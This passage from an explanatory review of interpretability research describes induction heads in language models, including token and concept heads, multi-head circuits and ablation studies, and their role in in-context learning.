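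Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group with their average values and asked the models to continue lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense tokens | Copying English words | Translations, synonyms, antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token induction heads | fails | unaffected | mostly unaffected |
| Concept induction heads | unaffected | unaffected | much worse |

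Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results. Models can still copy English words when either group of heads is removed, because the other group can copy them too. Ordinary text is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses the hand-built rule, and nonsense text is a better one.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, for example changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same meaning.

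The concept heads copy information that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues recorded these heads' outputs as Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them as the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. The copying matrix in the hand-built circuit can't do this, because it maps every token to itself and has no representation of meaning.

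### Induction heads that use more context

When the current token has several earlier matches, the basic circuit gives them all the same score. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and examined five induction heads in layer 15. One head attended most to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also attended to the tokens around each match. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

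In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz scrambled the phrase in three ways and presented each version three times in mixed order. The versions contain the same tokens, so the current token alone can't identify the right match. One head at first spread its attention over all versions, and later attended mainly to earlier copies of the current one. They suggest that the head may be learning from its prediction errors. But a fixed rule that matches several tokens, like the circuit D'Angelo and colleagues built, could produce much of the same pattern, because a version has no earlier copy to match until it appears a second time. Attention plots alone can't show which explanation is right.

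*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests on sequences of repeated chunks in which the correct successor depends on earlier context. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to the correct successor, while heads in earlier layers kept a generic pattern. Removing the induction heads severely reduced accuracy on these sequences in all the models tested. This shows that the heads are necessary for the task, but not which part of the model identifies the context. That may happen before an induction head reads the residual stream, since a head can only match information that its queries and keys already contain.

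### Why one head may not have one job

Counts of induction heads vary with the model and the criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that 7 of 1,024 heads passed thresholds for both matching and copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) required only matching and counted 13 to 15 heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. In models with a separate component for copying, the count fell to 4, and usually a single head did most of the matching.

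Several heads could each do the whole job, as in the small model that kept 98% accuracy with its strongest head alone. But several heads may also do a job together that none of them does alone. For example, a model might need the difference between the current token and the previous one. Softmax weights are never negative, so a single attention pattern can't add one token and subtract the other. Two heads can compute the difference if one attends to the current token and the other attends to the previous token and writes its negative, but neither head's attention pattern would show that they do this.

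In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report finding many patterns of this kind. They trained an auxiliary model to reproduce single layers of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features, each standing for one piece of information that the layer moves. Each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the auxiliary model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

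The features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, so those heads remain a sensible place to look for induction. Jobs also seem to be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues studied layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads. They needed about half as many active features to describe the values in both layers together as to describe each layer separately.

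A separate analysis of queries and keys reproduced the attention patterns almost entirely with about a thousand induction features. Some matched by surname, and others by syllables in words that start with C or K. The hand-built QK matrix matches only identical tokens.

They present these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The restricted version may also have done worse partly because it was harder to train. If the conclusion holds, though, removing one head is a poor way to find out what it does, because the removal damages several functions without fully eliminating any of them. Training can also shift work between heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, reports that the heads' induction scores mostly rose or fell together in a 14-million-parameter model, whereas in a 160-million-parameter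 model some heads grew stronger as others weakened.

MLPs may also contribute to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70m, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. But removing a whole MLP disrupts much besides copying, so this is weak evidence that the MLP belongs to the circuit.

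### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying couldn't account for this, so they suggested a looser rule, in which a head completes A′ B′ … A with B if A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B, as in translation. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They rated the evidence for their proposal as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large models.

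They used "in-context learning" to mean the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token, whereas many researchers use it to mean learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They also compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents a task, such as "give the opposite". To score a head, they averaged its output over normal prompts for a task and inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers. Heads scored higher if this raised the probability of the right answer more. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both this score and the induction score. But the top heads of each kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so removing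 induction heads also removes some heads that represent tasks.

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt accuracy on worked-example tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads hurt it badly. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for these tasks. On Olsson and colleagues' loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

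Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt's result is evidence against literal induction heads being the main mechanism for learning tasks from examples. It is weaker evidence against the looser rule, because their induction score uses random tokens and so selects heads that copy literally. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads are less useful for these tasks than concept and function-vector heads.

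Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, but these fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

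Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether the sudden formation of induction heads has to come first. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another with no training signal from tokens that repeat an earlier pair and so could be predicted by copying. Those tokens made up 31.7% of the text.

| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens excluded |
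| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose matching score ever passed 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so the drop in copying wasn't just due to less training signal. One of the tasks is to name a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where the ordinary model can copy it. When it couldn't do this, it did worse than the other model. On the loss measure, only the ordinary model showed the sudden improvement.

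Learning from examples therefore doesn't require the sudden rise of induction heads, at least for these tasks. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, although a larger pair of models gave similar results. Some induction remained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn from examples without any.

In the second model, heads often matched without copying. Of the ten heads that were best at matching, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The matching may be partly a by-product of previous-token heads, which models also need for other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the layer-4 output of a partly trained model, with its previous-token heads, into an untrained one, the best matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.
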